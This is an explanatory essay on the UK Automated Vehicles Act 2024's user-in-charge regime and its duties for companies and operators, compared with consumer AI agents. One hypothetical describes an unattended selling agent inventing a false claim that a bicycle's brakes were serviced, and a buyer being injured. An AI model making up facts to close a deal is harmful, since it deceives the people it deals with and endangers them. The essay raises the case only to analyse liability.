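# The UK user-in-charge and whether its division of responsibility suits consumer AI agents

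## The UK law and the question it raises for AI agents

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will let cars drive themselves on roads in Great Britain. It centres on a new legal status, the user-in-charge, which applies to a person who is in a self-driving car and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature drives. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, but keeps many of a driver's other duties. Some policy researchers treat this arrangement as a model for AI agents, programs that buy things, send messages and run other errands for their users.

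In a hypothetical journey, a woman joins the motorway, switches on the car's self-driving feature and opens a paperback. She can't read on her phone, because the ban on using a mobile phone in the driving seat still applies. A few miles on, the car misses a temporary 50 mph limit, and a camera records it doing 62 mph.

Before the Act, she would have been responsible for the speeding because she was the driver. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the driver of a conventional car must follow the rules of the road, even with an assistance system switched on. However good the system is, the driver must keep watching what the car does and be ready to step in, which a driver absorbed in a novel is not doing.

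Under the Act, if the government has authorised the feature for that road and those conditions, she has committed no speeding offence. The car has committed what section 44 calls a "traffic infraction", meaning anything that would be an offence, or would attract a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The company behind the car answers to a regulator for the infraction. *Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a very similar case. It is the report in which the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law of England and Wales and of Scotland, recommended the reform. In its example, a camera catches a car at 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, and the police write to the registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. If the fault seems to lie in the software, the police pass the case to the regulator, who investigates and settles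 it with the company.

The scheme divides responsibility among three parties. The user-in-charge is always a human inside the vehicle, fit and qualified to drive, who may have to take over if the car issues a transition demand, a signal to assume control by the end of a set period. The authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually a manufacturer or software developer, legally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Every authorised vehicle must have such an entity, which is listed by name in a public register.

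The third party, the licensed operator, is a company licensed to detect and respond to problems on no-user-in-charge journeys, when the feature drives without needing anyone in the vehicle who could take over. An airport shuttle or an empty delivery van might travel this way. The commissions expected most operators to work from a remote centre, where staff answer alerts from the vehicle and do not watch the road. One company may be both entity and operator. The car carrying the woman with the paperback has an entity but no operator. A driverless taxi would have both, and someone asleep in it would be a passenger with none of a driver's duties.

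### Where the Act came from

The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles asked the two commissions to review the law, and in November 2018 they published the first of three consultation papers. They received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings before reporting in January 2022 with 75 recommendations. The government responded that August, and the Act became law on 20 May 2024.

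Much of the reasoning was based on what the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission called the problem of passivity. Research on human factors had found that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it. Once their eyes and minds leave the road, they have only a limited ability to respond to what happens there. The commissions therefore thought it wrong to blame people for failing to notice a problem when the car does nearly all the driving and they have to catch the rest. Those who responded to the consultations also wanted a clear line between systems that need attention and systems that do not. So the scheme classes a feature in law as either self-driving or not, and the person in the seat as either a user-in-charge or a driver.

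The core of the Act covers England, Wales and Scotland, so it is slightly imprecise to call it UK law, as people often do. Northern Ireland has its own road traffic law, and only some of the Act's general and consequential provisions extend there.

Most of the scheme has yet to start, which matters more for anyone who wants to copy it. The August 2024 text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks all the sections on the user-in-charge as not in force. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and in June 2026 ministers were still consulting on a draft, published as *Automated vehicles* (2026). The official page for the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* gives 2027 as the date for putting the Act into effect. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects this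 in the second half of that year.

Some parts of the regime are already law. Since January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed in May (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*). Uber and the British company Wayve also began rides with drivers still on board, which Lewis (2026) described as the country's first autonomous rides in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*.

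For now, the woman on the motorway is still legally the driver and is responsible for speeding. No court has had to apply the immunity, and no regulator has had to decide what penalty a company should face when a car does 62 in a 50 zone. The scheme is carefully argued, but anyone who adapts it for AI agents will be using a design that has not been tested in practice.

### Crime, regulation and compensation

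Suppose the speeding car also runs into the back of a van and breaks the van driver's wrist. Who is liable then becomes three separate questions, each with its own answer under the UK scheme.

The user-in-charge's immunity applies to criminal liability, where the state prosecutes a wrongdoer and penalties can range from a fine to prison. The offence does not pass to the company instead. The commissions did not think it right to prosecute a company for a vehicle's actions merely because a human driver would have been prosecuted for them. They wanted companies to report mistakes and learn from them, and thought regulation was a better tool for that. Companies can still commit crimes under the Act. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) mentions two: misleading regulators about information relevant to safety, and failing to comply with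 a statutory notice.

The regulator can penalise companies that the government has authorised or licensed. It can order a company to put something right, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, which for a carmaker could be far worse than a fine. These penalties do not involve a conviction, and the commissions did not want them to be automatic. A human driver who stops in a box junction can expect a £130 fine. If a self-driving car stopped there, the regulator would investigate how and why, give the company a chance to dispute the finding, and then impose whatever sanction it thought fitting.

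Compensation for the van driver's wrist is a matter of civil liability, which the scheme leaves to an older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The van driver would not have to prove that anybody was at fault. The car's insurer would pay, and might then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the van driver, possibly the manufacturer. One collision could therefore lead to an insurance payment and a regulator's inquiry into the company, without a driving conviction for anyone.

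These distinctions are easily lost when the scheme is applied to other technologies. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that draws lessons from the Act for AI agents, describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for offences that result from the way the vehicle drives. This is imprecise, because under the Act the company answers to a regulator for an infraction and is not guilty of the driving offence. The difference matters because an answer to one of the three questions doesn't settle the others. Someone might well think that the user of an AI agent should never be prosecuted for what it did overnight, but should still pay for the damage.

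### AI agents that act for ordinary people

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with real effects, such as purchases or messages, for a private person. It can buy a train ticket, not just recommend a train as a chatbot would. Interface defines agents more generally as systems that can plan and carry out a sequence of actions for a user without continuous supervision. An agent is typically built around a large general-purpose AI model, with software known as scaffolding that connects the model to outside tools such as a web browser.

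Older assistants such as Siri and Alexa could also act, within narrow limits. Agents differ from them in that nobody programs their steps in advance. The user states a goal, often a vague one, and the agent works out what to do, adjusting when it meets obstacles. The same request may therefore lead to different actions on different days, and neither the user nor the developer (the company that builds or supplies the agent, including its model and surrounding software) can list beforehand everything the agent might do.

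Interface's examples from April 2025 include scheduling meetings and ordering groceries, and it names OpenAI's Operator among the early products. Even the most advanced agents then on sale needed regular check-ins and sign-off from their users. Agents have since become much more capable, and people can leave them alone for longer. An unattended agent is one that keeps acting while its user is not watching and may be unable to step in quickly. The comparison with self-driving cars is closest for these agents.

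Suppose a man wants to sell his old bicycle. He gives his agent some photographs and access to his account on a marketplace site, tells it to get at least £150, and goes to bed. The agent writes the listing and answers buyers' questions. When one buyer asks about the brakes, the agent replies that a shop serviced them in the spring. That is false, and the man never said it. By morning the agent has agreed a price of £170. The buyer collects the bicycle, trusts the brakes on a steep hill and is badly hurt.

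Like the woman on the motorway, the seller was not watching when a machine took the step that went wrong. But she has a statute written for her situation, with an official test that the car had to pass and an insurer ready to pay, whereas he would have to rely on general law. Interface expects existing liability rules to cover agents, at least in the European Union and the United States, but thinks it will be very hard to work out whether the developer, the user or anyone at all should be liable for a harm that neither intended nor foresaw. Different companies may also have trained the model, written the scaffolding and designed the product the seller used, and an injured buyer could struggle to show which of them caused the fall.

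Interface asks whether, when an agent misreads what its user wanted, the user should have given clearer instructions or the developer should have built an agent that copes with unclear ones. In the bicycle case, the answer seems to be some of each. The man knew the state of his brakes and the agent had no means of finding out, so it seems to be his duty to supply the facts about his own property. But he had no way of knowing how often the agent invents missing details. The developer could have tested for that and made the agent stop and ask. Other duties are much harder to assign, such as reading messages before they go out, noticing that a sale has gone wrong, and calling it off in time.

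The question is which duties should stay with a lay user and which should pass to a company that a regulator or court can hold to account. On one view, responsibility should move towards developers as agents gain autonomy. On another, it should stay with users, because people should answer for the agents they send out. On a third, any unattended agent should need a licensed operator, much as the Act requires for a car with nobody in position to drive. All three views must account for the variety of tasks an agent may do, such as selling a bicycle or disputing a gas bill. Driving, by contrast, is a single, well-understood activity, and the law imposed duties on drivers long before any car could drive itself.

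## What a user-in-charge is excused from and still answers for

Sections 46 to 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* determine what the state can prosecute a user-in-charge for. She generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, but there are four exceptions. She keeps nearly all the other duties of an ordinary driver, and section 54 adds an offence that only a user-in-charge can commit.

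None of this applies yet. All six sections are still labelled "prospective" in the version of the Act updated to 12 June 2026. Ministers will bring them into force by regulations and may choose different days for different purposes. They also cannot authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, and the consultation on those principles was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS. The UK government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* leaves it to other rules to cover the safety of handing control back to the user-in-charge.

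### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Under section 46, an individual is a vehicle's user-in-charge if the vehicle is authorised and has an authorised user-in-charge feature, that feature is engaged, and the individual is in the vehicle and in position to control its motion but is not doing so.

A user who sincerely believes her car drives itself does not meet the first condition if the government has not authorised the feature. She is the driver and answers for everything the car does. Simmons & Simmons read the marketing restrictions that start on 7 January 2027 as an attempt to draw a clear line between self-driving systems and those that only assist a driver. A car may have several features, and the authorisation must specify whether each works with or without a user-in-charge.

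The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the Act to define when a feature counts as engaged. Under their definition, a feature would stay engaged from the moment somebody switched it on until a person took control, a transition period ran out, or the trip ended in one of several ways. A system that had broken down would still count as engaged, so the user would not answer for a car that ran out of control down a hill or stopped dead in its lane. Parliament instead left the matter to each authorisation, which must specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged. The immunity could therefore start and stop at different moments in different models of car.

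The commissions took longer to decide that a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. They had already ruled out one who takes over by remote link, because remote staff need a reliable connection, training, suitable equipment and a manageable workload, which the commissions thought an organisation should provide. But in their third consultation paper they suggested that a user-in-charge might stand outside the car, provided she kept it in "direct sight". They were thinking of features such as self-parking, where the owner might wait on the pavement and help if needed.

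Of the 79 people and organisations who answered that question, 37 agreed, four disagreed outright and 38 answered "other", but the doubts of this last group prevailed. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that a driver needs to see along the vehicle's path, not just see the vehicle. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scottish advocates, doubted that having the car in view would be enough for anyone to regain the necessary control. Even the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which might have been expected to want the flexibility, could not think of a feature that would use it. The person holding the control in existing remote-control parking is a driver, and nobody expects the owner to watch during automated valet parking.

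The commissions concluded that it would be unsafe to rely on anyone to answer a transition demand after leaving the vehicle. Such a person is likely to be busy with something else and may have her back to the car. The commissions considered phone alerts but decided that they would not replace the full set of visual, audible and tactile warnings inside the car. Those warnings reach someone who has the controls in front of her and a view of the road, while a phone alert may reach her in a shop. The user of an unattended AI agent is usually doing something else too, and a notification may be the only warning she gets.

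Some future vehicles might still need a human nearby. The commissions imagined a refuse truck moving slowly along a street while a worker empties the bins and responds to alerts, or an attendant looking after self-driving cars in a car park. They thought a licensed operator should be responsible in such cases, and should supply the equipment, train the staff and monitor their performance. A feature that does not need a responsible person in the vehicle belongs in the no-user-in-charge category, even if a worker is close by.

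A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat for a nap no longer meets the definition, but under section 49 she keeps the legal duties of the role until somebody else takes over the role, takes control of the vehicle or disengages the feature. She also risks prosecution under section 53, which makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road with nobody in position to control it, unless it is on an authorised no-user-in-charge journey with a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

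The commissions recommended going further, with an offence of being carried in such a car without a user-in-charge. They had in mind a group of drunk friends who all sit in the passenger seats because none of them wants the responsibility. The equivalent offence in the Act applies to people who use the vehicle or who cause or permit someone else to use it, and Part 2 has no separate offence of merely being carried.

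### What the immunity covers

Section 47 gives anyone who was the user-in-charge at the time of the act immunity from offences "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". These include misuse of signals and lights, but not offences concerning the driver's condition or qualifications. Section 52 extends the immunity to conduct that leads to a penalty charge, such as driving in a bus lane. Section 54 confirms that a user-in-charge cannot be guilty of dangerous or careless driving, or of causing death by either, because of what the car does while she has the immunity.

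The commissions called the excused activity dynamic driving. On their test, an offence arises from it if it involves a breach of a duty to watch the road and respond by steering, accelerating, braking, indicating or turning on lights. They regarded the immunity as essential because the law cannot tell people they need not pay attention to the driving and then prosecute them for failing to do so. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm that responded to the consultation, argued that without an immunity, cautious users would watch the road anyway for fear of prosecution, and the car would lose much of its purpose. The Department for Transport adds that many road offences are strict liability, so the prosecution need not prove that the driver was at fault. Without the immunity, a user reading a book could not defend herself against those charges by showing that she had done nothing wrong.

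The line between the driving duties a user-in-charge is excused from and the duties they keep is hard to apply, because driving offences have accumulated over some 90 years without much consistency about whom they bind. Only drivers have a duty to belt up a child, though it has nothing to do with steering or braking. The ban on stopping on a motorway carriageway does concern driving, yet it binds everyone who uses the motorway. The law on collisions has to be split. Stopping after a crash is part of driving, so the car handles it, but the user must exchange details and report the crash to the police.

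The commissions suggested writing a general principle into the Act with two lists of common offences, those a user-in-charge is excused from and those they still answer for. Parliament kept the principle but gave only a few examples. Section 50 lets ministers clarify or change how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge, and section 51 makes newer laws subject to the immunity unless they clearly provide otherwise. Where ministers have not clarified whether the immunity covers an offence, the courts will have to decide.

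### Just after the user takes over

A user becomes a driver as soon as she takes control, with a driver's full liability. This could be very unfair. In an example from the commissions' consultation, a self-driving car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user notices and grabs the wheel. She is now driving the wrong way, which is an offence even if she is only trying to get out of the street.

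The commissions first proposed a defence for a driver who could show that a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. Most respondents liked the idea, but many thought the test too harsh. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, said that even good drivers differ in skill and that each driver's skill varies from moment to moment. A team at Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, described someone who looks up from another activity, sees a crash coming and reacts before she fully understands the situation. She may well respond worse than someone who was already driving, even if she does her best, and punishing her for it would probably not make anyone safer.

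The commissions accepted this and changed the test. A court would ask whether her driving was as good as anyone could fairly expect from a careful and competent driver in that situation. Section 47(3) follows their recommendation. After the person takes over, the immunity still covers an offence that results from something the car did earlier, unless the offence also results from the person's own driving falling below that standard.

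The Department for Transport has since described the rule in the older, stricter terms, as a protection for cases where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided the offence". Its explanatory notes use much the same wording, but they are not part of the Act, and a court would presumably follow the words Parliament passed. Users who relied on the official summary, though, might think they had less protection than they do and hesitate to correct a car's mistake, a hesitation the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had warned the commissions about.

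### The four exceptions

Section 48 takes the immunity away in four situations.

One exception to the user-in-charge's immunity applies when the car has properly asked her to take over and the set period has run out. She then answers for what happens next, even if she never touched the wheel. Ignoring this transition demand is not an offence in itself, so if the car then parks safely and legally at the roadside, nobody has broken the law. But the Law Commissions expected early systems to come to a gradual stop in lane. On a motorway, the user could then be guilty of stopping unnecessarily on the carriageway, and perhaps of careless or even dangerous driving. The Commissions wanted the penalty to depend on the consequences, so that it would shrink as cars got better at handling these situations without a driver.

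The authorisation must require the car to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. If the car breaches that requirement and the breach causes the offence, the user regains immunity. So a user might answer for a slow stop in lane that regulators had accepted, but not for a swerve across two lanes when the car's rules required it to slow down.

Several respondents asked what would happen to someone who had a heart attack or a stroke just as the demand came. The commissions thought the general criminal law usually excuses such people, but often through an unsuitable defence. They cited two diabetic defendants in England. One had taken his insulin and not eaten, and could plead automatism, a defence that leads to acquittal, because the insulin came from outside his body. The other had failed to take his insulin and had to plead insanity, because the cause was the diabetes itself. The commissions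 preferred to wait for wider reform in England and Wales, but recommended a specific defence for users-in-charge in Scotland. The sections on the user-in-charge contain no such defence for either jurisdiction.

Parking is another exception. A user-in-charge answers for where the car has stopped if she voluntarily leaves it there, even if she didn't choose the spot. The commissions reasoned that stopping awkwardly is part of driving, but that the user decides whether to walk away from a badly placed car. They also wanted to change current parking enforcement as little as possible. The word "voluntarily" presumably protects a user whom paramedics have lifted out of the car.

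The user answers for unpaid tolls and road charges, such as London's congestion charge. The commissions considered choosing the route to be the user's responsibility at this level of automation, so she has to check what her journey will cost.

The last exception concerns deliberate interference. France had dealt with misuse differently. Under its rules of April 2021, the person behind the wheel escapes criminal responsibility for the car's manoeuvres only if she engaged the system in line with its terms of use. Some British respondents wanted a similar rule. DAC Beachcroft and the accountancy firm KPMG both argued that a user who wrongly switched the system on in conditions it could not handle should lose her immunity.

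The commissions rejected this. Terms of use might contain long lists of conditions that users would have to interpret on the road. If a sub-clause ruled out heavy rain, the user would have to decide whether the rain was heavy or only moderate. Worse, manufacturers write the terms, so they would have a reason to keep adding conditions if doing so shifted blame to the user. The commissions also thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to check such a list before pressing a button, when the technology's appeal is that it makes driving easier.

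The Law Commissions wanted the car to enforce its own limits. If the rain is too heavy for the system to work safely, for example, the user should not be able to switch it on. Responsibility for staying within the authorised locations and circumstances would then rest with the company that designed the system, which knows far more than the user about what it can handle. This seems the easiest part of the reasoning behind the immunity to apply to AI agents, because their developers also write terms of use, which few users study before asking an agent to do something like buy a train ticket.

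But under section 48, a user loses the immunity if the feature is running outside its authorised locations and circumstances because she deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or because someone else did and she knew. The commissions imagined someone putting a weight on the driving seat to fool the occupancy sensor, blowing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that a system designed not to run in freezing weather would start, or installing rogue software.

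This is narrower than the commissions' recommendation, which would also have ended the immunity whenever a user deliberately interfered with how the system worked. Suppose a user covers a camera as a joke on a motorway where the feature is authorised, and the car drifts out of its lane. On the wording of section 48, she seems to keep her immunity unless the authorisation excludes a covered camera from the permitted circumstances. She could still face other charges, including the dangerous-state offence described below. A user who switches the system on in the wrong place by mistake, without interfering with anything, also keeps the immunity, because if the car allowed it, the fault is in the car.

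A user may also rely on an authorisation that the government has since suspended or narrowed. Section 51 protects her if she could not reasonably have known about the change. The Department for Transport was still asking in December 2025 how companies should tell users about such changes.

### Duties that stay with the user

For every other purpose, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The commissions had recommended new offences for users-in-charge who are unfit or unqualified to drive, but this one rule brings in existing driving law wholesale. The main duties are these:

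- She must have insurance for the vehicle.
- She must keep it roadworthy, which the commissions took to include installing safety-critical software updates. They hoped that cars would eventually warn owners about faults, or refuse to run without an update, and wanted ministers to be able to move some of this duty to the company. Until then they did not want to leave a gap.
- She must load it safely, which means securing the load and keeping within the limits on weight and size.
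- She must make sure that child passengers wear seat belts.
- After a collision she must exchange details and, in some cases, report it to the police. A user deep in her book might not notice a scrape. Under a case from 1948, *Harding v Price*, she has a defence if she did not know about the accident, but she has to prove that.
- She must be fit and qualified to drive, with the right licence, adequate eyesight and no more alcohol or drugs in her body than a driver may have.

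A user-in-charge must be fit to drive because she may have to take over at some point. This may be the duty that surprises people most, since sitting in the driving seat over the alcohol limit is a crime even if the car does all the driving. Of the 71 respondents who answered the commissions' question on these requirements, 59 agreed with them. She must also stay awake. The Department for Transport expects her to be able to use the car's built-in screen for things other than driving, because it will switch off automatically when a transition demand comes. The department has also asked whether users should need special training.

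Under a proviso in section 49, treating the user as the driver does not make the car's behaviour hers when she did not in fact bring it about. This makes sense while she has immunity. It is less clear how the proviso applies once she has lost it, for example because a transition period has expired. The commissions expected her to be criminally liable for anything the car did from then on. A defence lawyer might argue that the proviso still requires some link between her conduct and the car's, though failing to take over when asked would often provide one.

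### Using a car in an obviously dangerous state

Before the Act, a person could commit dangerous driving either by driving badly or by driving well in an obviously dangerous vehicle. In *R v Crossman*, a driver set off with a load he had not properly secured to his trailer. It fell off and killed a pedestrian, and a court found him guilty of causing death by reckless driving, the predecessor of causing death by dangerous driving.

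The commissions thought that a user-in-charge who did the same thing deserved the same punishment. But they also wanted to reassure users that they could not be convicted of dangerous driving for what happened while the car drove itself, as long as they had not overridden or interfered with the system. The existing offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition was too minor to use instead, because its maximum penalty is usually a £2,500 fine and three penalty points, even if someone dies. So the commissions separated using a dangerous vehicle from driving dangerously and recommended a new offence for it.

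Under section 54 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits an offence if, when the self-driving feature was engaged, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the vehicle made it dangerous to use in that way. The state of the vehicle includes anything it carries and how that is attached. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for the basic offence, five years if it causes serious injury, and life if it causes death, with disqualification from driving in each case.

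If a strap that looked sound works loose an hour into the journey, the user has not committed this offence, because nobody would have noticed a problem when she handed control to the car. Her duty is to check what she can see before handing over. The man who put his bicycle up for sale and went to bed had a similar opportunity, because he could have told his agent about the brakes before leaving it to deal with buyers.

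### Who has to prove what

Under section 51, a defendant who relies on the immunity in criminal proceedings must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had already expired. She normally needs to show only that this is more likely than not, but she may have little evidence except her own word and the car's data.

The user-in-charge has a lighter burden if she says that the car failed to deal safely with an expired transition demand. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is sensible, because she could hardly be expected to prove how the software should have behaved. For the exceptions on parking, tolls and interference, section 51 places no burden on her, so the prosecution presumably has to show that they apply.

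Much will depend on who has access to the records. If an authorisation covers more than one feature, ministers must word it so that it is possible to tell which feature, if any, is engaged at a given moment. They can also require companies to collect and share data. The Act's examples of possible recipients include public authorities and private businesses, such as insurers, but not the user. The company holding the data may prefer a finding that the user was driving, because if the car was driving itself, the company will have to explain the infraction to the regulator.

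### One journey with four faults

Suppose the woman with the paperback has a wardrobe to deliver. She straps it to the roof of the car, drives to the motorway and switches on the self-driving feature. In this example, the government has authorised the feature for motorways and town streets, but only in temperatures above freezing. Including town streets may be optimistic, since the commissions expected the first such features to work only on motorway-type roads.

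If a car driving itself misses a temporary speed limit and does 62 mph in a 50 zone, the user-in-charge is not guilty of speeding, provided she can prove that the self-driving feature was on and that she had not let a transition demand (the car's request that she take over) expire without taking control. The company responsible for the feature answers to the regulator for the speeding.

A few miles later the wardrobe slides off and badly injures a motorcyclist. One of the straps was hanging loose when she switched the feature on, and any careful person would have seen it. Although the car was driving well, she has committed the new offence of causing serious injury by using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. She may also be guilty of ordinary dangerous driving for the stretch she drove herself, up to the motorway. If the strap had looked sound and then snapped, she would not be guilty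 of the new offence, but she could still be charged with the lesser offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition, which does not require the danger to be obvious. Either way, stopping is left to the car, but she must give her details and make sure the police know.

If the car stops itself on double yellow lines and the user-in-charge gets out and leaves it there, she is responsible for the parking penalty, even though she didn't choose the spot. She would have kept her immunity if she had stayed in her seat with the self-driving feature engaged.

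It is below freezing when she leaves, so the self-driving feature will not start. While she watches, her brother-in-law warms the temperature sensor with a hairdryer. The car sets off, fails to stop on the ice and slides through a red light. She has lost her immunity because she knew he had interfered with the car so that it would drive itself in conditions it was not authorised for, and she can expect to answer for the red light as the driver. If he had done it before she came downstairs and not told her, she would still be immune, and the regulator might ask the company why warming the sensor was enough to make the feature start.

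## How companies answer for the way a vehicle drives

Under the Act, a company's responsibility for a self-driving car starts when it asks the government to accept that the car can drive itself in certain places and conditions, and lasts for as long as the car is in use. If the car sets off across ice because somebody warmed one sensor with a hairdryer, the car has a design fault and the company has to answer for it.

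### The self-driving test

Under the test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle's makers must have designed or adapted it with the intention that one of its features will let it travel autonomously, and the feature must be able to do so safely and legally.

A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment, not a person, controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". This excludes any system that relies on a human to catch its mistakes, however rare they are, even if that human works in an office. A car would fail the test if a technician had to follow it on a screen and brake whenever the software missed a cyclist. A car that stops by itself and then requests permission from remote staff to go round a fallen branch could still pass, because nobody has to be ready to intervene immediately.

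The reference to intention leaves companies a choice. A carmaker with a very capable system can still sell it as driver assistance and tell customers to keep watching the road. The system is then not a self-driving feature, the customer remains the driver, and the company takes on none of the duties of an authorised self-driving entity. In exchange, the company cannot market the car as self-driving, and its customers cannot read while the car drives. The developer of an AI agent could make a similar choice by telling users to check everything the agent does, even if the developer doubts that many of them will.

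Safety and legality are matters of degree. A vehicle travels safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament left the transport secretary to judge what is acceptable. A vehicle must meet both conditions, so a car that never hit anything but regularly crept over stop lines could still fail.

The test also applies to a particular location and set of circumstances, so a car might pass for a dry motorway but fail for nearby streets.

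### The standard of a careful and competent driver

When judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to the statement of safety principles. Under section 2, the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. Later versions take effect after 40 days unless either House votes against them, so ministers will find the principles easier to revise than to introduce.

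"At least as safe" allows for a higher standard, and people have disagreed for years about what that standard should be. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the last government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics thought it unambitious, while others doubted the technology could meet it.

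The draft of June 2026 sets the standard at the lowest level the Act permits, equivalent to that of a careful and competent driver. In its consultation on the draft, the government argues that this is well above the average standard of driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. It also found no agreed way to define or measure a higher standard. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which could come into force in early 2027, uses much the same standard. Ministers think stricter British rules would delay cars they expect to save lives.

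Most of the evidence that cars can do this well comes from one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its research covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The government accepts that results may differ for other companies and on British roads. The research also compared Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show that the cars match a careful and competent driver.

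The draft describes how a good driver behaves instead of setting a numerical target, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful crash figures, and those figures would arrive only after the decision to authorise. Its ten principles include obeying traffic laws and temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably, and responding safely to the emergency services. A vehicle should also recognise its own limits and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, such as cyclists.

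This approach borrows from the driving test. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which employs Britain's driving examiners, has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark would be a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

Ministers believe that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This seems plausible, but software can drive well in a test and still make a rare mistake that no human would, and at first nobody will have enough British data to rule that out. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the trade body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clearer definitions, objective metrics and practical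 requirements for evidence. The request is reasonable, because the government's earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and members of the public who discussed the phrase in workshops often found it ambiguous.

### What an authorisation contains

An authorisation may cover a single vehicle or a whole type, such as one model from one manufacturer. It is separate from type approval, which checks whether a new model meets technical standards, but the Department for Transport intends the Vehicle Certification Agency to carry out both.

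Under section 4, the authorisation classifies each self-driving feature as user-in-charge or no-user-in-charge and states its authorised locations and circumstances. Suppose the woman with the paperback has a car with one feature that drives on motorways while she sits behind the wheel, and another that takes the empty car from the entrance of a multi-storey car park to a free space. The government would classify the motorway feature as user-in-charge and the parking feature as no-user-in-charge. It could list the car park as a location, since locations need not be roads. A licensed operator must oversee the car once she gets out at the barrier and it drives off to park.

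Ministers can set further initial and ongoing requirements for vehicles by regulation. The Department for Transport suggests that a vehicle might have to recognise when it has left its authorised conditions, or detect how many passengers and how much cargo it is carrying to prevent overloading.

Section 7 requires ministers to make rules for any user-in-charge feature that must be able to issue transition demands. As far as reasonably practicable, these rules must ensure that:

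- anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand;
- the user has long enough to prepare and take control;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the period ends;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The Act sets no minimum period. An existing United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, but the newer draft regulation would let each manufacturer justify its own figure. The Department for Transport has asked whether Britain should set a minimum.

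The department has also asked when a change to a car's software should require a new authorisation. A company could not reasonably apply again for every minor correction, but a large update might make the car drive quite differently from the version the government tested. Developers of AI agents would face the same problem more often, since they can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

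### The entity and the operator

Under section 6, the authorised self-driving entity must make sure the vehicle keeps passing the self-driving test. If the software mishandles a new road layout three years after the sale, the entity has to deal with the problem, even though the car has not changed since the government approved it.

An entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing, and competent to do what the authorisation requires. To assess repute, the Department for Transport would look at criminal convictions and any disciplinary record with other regulators. It wants the entity to have enough money to update software for the life of the vehicle, respond to the regulator, and pay any penalties or redress. A small company might show this with an overdraft facility or insurance rather than cash reserves. To show competence, an entity might have to submit a safety management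 system that sets out who is responsible for what and which skills they need.

The financial requirement matters because a car may outlast the business that made its software. The Act requires ministers to design the rules so that each car always has an entity, but it doesn't specify what they should do if an entity goes bankrupt and no other company wants to take responsibility for its cars. The government would then presumably have to suspend or withdraw the cars' authorisation, and the owners would have to drive.

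A licensed operator must meet the same three conditions, but its job under section 12 is to deal with problems during a no-user-in-charge journey. The department's examples include a breakdown, a badly secured load, a passenger in difficulty and an emergency where someone has to talk to the police or the public. The operator would need to monitor the state of its vehicles and might have to send out a support crew.

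Its staff may also help the car to drive, within limits. The department distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant might identify an object in the road or suggest a route around it, but the software makes the final decision and should not depend on the assistant for safety. A remote driver steers and brakes. Remote driving might be useful for moving a broken-down vehicle to the side of the road at low speed, or for taking a lorry the last mile from the motorway to a depot. It also creates new risks, because the connection may lag or fail and the driver sees less of the surroundings.

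The department has asked, but not yet decided, how many vehicles one assistant may support, how long a shift may last and what training the staff need. Much of what an operator's licence means in practice will depend on the answers. An operator may hire other companies for some of the work, such as maintenance or even running the remote centre, but the operator remains legally responsible.

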